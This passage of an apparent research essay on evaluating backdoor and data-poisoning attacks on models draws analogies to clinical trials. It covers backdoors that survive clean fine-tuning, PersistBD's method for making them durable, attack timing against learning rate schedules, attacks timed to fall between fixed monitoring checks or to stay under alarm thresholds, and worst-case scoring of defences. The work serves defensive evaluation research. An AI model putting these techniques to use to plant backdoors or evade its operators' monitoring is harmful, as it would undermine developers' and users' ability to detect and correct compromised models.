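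A follow-up should therefore describe the training and its dose, not just the number of rounds or epochs. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) always used 25 epochs of clean fine-tuning on a backdoored model that reasons in internal numbers instead of words, but varied the learning rate, which determines how far each step moves the parameters. At the two lower rates, ASR stayed at 99 to 100%. At a rate about three times the higher of these, it ended at 33%, 69% or 0%, depending on a setting that pulls the parameters towards zero. Clean accuracy was at least 99% throughout, so only a developer who chose the right settings could have removed the backdoor, but doing so would have caused almost no loss of accuracy.

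The 14-billion-parameter model in *Thought-Transfer* likewise kept its planted behaviour after three poisoned epochs followed by three clean ones. A more aggressive clean stage might have removed it. The most useful test uses the later training stages the developer actually plans to run, much as a treatment-policy estimand in medicine counts whatever happens to patients after they start a drug.

### Attackers who adapt to the measurement

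An attacker can learn when a model will be tested and hide the attack until afterwards. A virus can evolve resistance to a drug, but it cannot learn that investigators will test for it in week 24 and stay hidden until week 25. People in medicine also respond to endpoints, as the trials with switched outcomes show. Registers and journals can hold investigators to a plan, but they cannot make an attacker register one.

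When a metric measures success over a fixed window, an attack can score higher by being timed to suit that window. Suppose a benchmark lets an attack use 50 of its 500 rounds, and the score is the mean ASR over the last 50. Poisoning the last 50 rounds will usually score best, since an early backdoor has time to fade. Researchers who compete on that score will produce late attacks, even if real attackers have more to gain from early ones. Reporting the score for several attack windows would reduce this incentive.

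The effect of an attack's timing also depends on the developer's learning rate schedule. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B at a constant learning rate, poison at the beginning mostly failed, and poison at the end worked if there were at least about 100 poisoned examples. When they lowered the learning rate steadily during training, late poison failed as well, because the model was hardly changing by then. Spreading the poison evenly worked best under both schedules. A benchmark that tested only late attacks with the falling learning rate would have made the model look far safer than it was.

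Attackers can adapt to monitoring in the same way. If an operator checks clean accuracy every tenth round, an attack that lowers it only during the nine rounds between checks goes unnoticed. If the operator instead checks each round with probability 0.1, the average number of checks is the same, but the chance of at least one check during those nine rounds is $1-0.9^9$, or 61%. Fixed thresholds have a similar weakness. An attacker who knows that a five-point drop will raise an alarm can tune the attack to cause a three-point drop.

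Attackers can also aim for lasting effect, so replacing final-round ASR with a measure of it does not solve the problem. PersistBD, a method developed by Zhan and colleagues, trains a backdoored model further before the attacker hands it to the customer. This extra training strengthens the backdoor and makes it conflict less with the customer's later training. The attacker does not need the customer's data but must know what kind of task the customer has in mind.

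| Parameters | After SFT, ordinary backdoor | After SFT, PersistBD | After reinforcement learning, ordinary backdoor | After reinforcement learning, PersistBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 21% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 74% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 37% | 8% | 36% |

Both versions of the 7-billion-parameter model ended up solving 9.0% of a standard set of programming tasks, so the customer would have seen no difference in performance. The ordinary backdoor's 20% came from an attack that nobody had designed to last, so it does not show that lasting backdoors are hard to make.

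The same caution applies to Chen and colleagues' benchmark. Neurotoxin was built to be durable, but most of the other attacks they tested were not designed mainly for stability over the last tenth of training. A poor score on a new measure may mean that attackers will do badly in practice, or only that researchers have not yet optimised their attacks for that measure. Retuning each attack for the new measure would help show which explanation is right.

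#### Averages and worst cases

A trial reports the average effect over patients, and this makes sense because the disease does not choose which patients receive which drug. An attacker who knows the defence will choose the attack that works best against it. The relevant quantity for a defence $d$ is then the highest expected success over the attacks $a$ that the attacker can carry out:

$$R(d) = \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[Y(a,d)\right]$$

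In Dao and colleagues' tests, Krum stopped the attack with random draws but not the single-round attack, and the trimmed mean did the reverse. The attack success rate (ASR) averaged over the two schedules is about 41% under both defences. But an attacker who picks the schedule can reach an ASR of 75.8% against Krum and 82.6% against the trimmed mean, so neither defence is adequate.

This worst case assumes that the attacker knows the defence, which Dao and colleagues' threat model rules out. An attacker who has to guess might wrongly choose the single-round attack against the trimmed mean. But the defence may not stay secret, and an attacker who can make several attempts can try both schedules.

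The maximum is also harder to establish than an average. Researchers can test only the attacks they know, so apart from chance errors, the highest ASR they find is a lower bound on what the best attack would achieve. A larger trial makes the estimate of a drug's average effect more precise, but repeating the same attack doesn't show how well an untried one would work. Anthropic's system card similarly warns that a model may do well against a fixed set of known prompt injection attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones.

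Publishing a defence can make its test results obsolete. In Li and colleagues' experiments, randomly shrinking and padding images stopped the attacks, but this no longer worked once the attacker made similar changes to the poisoned training images.
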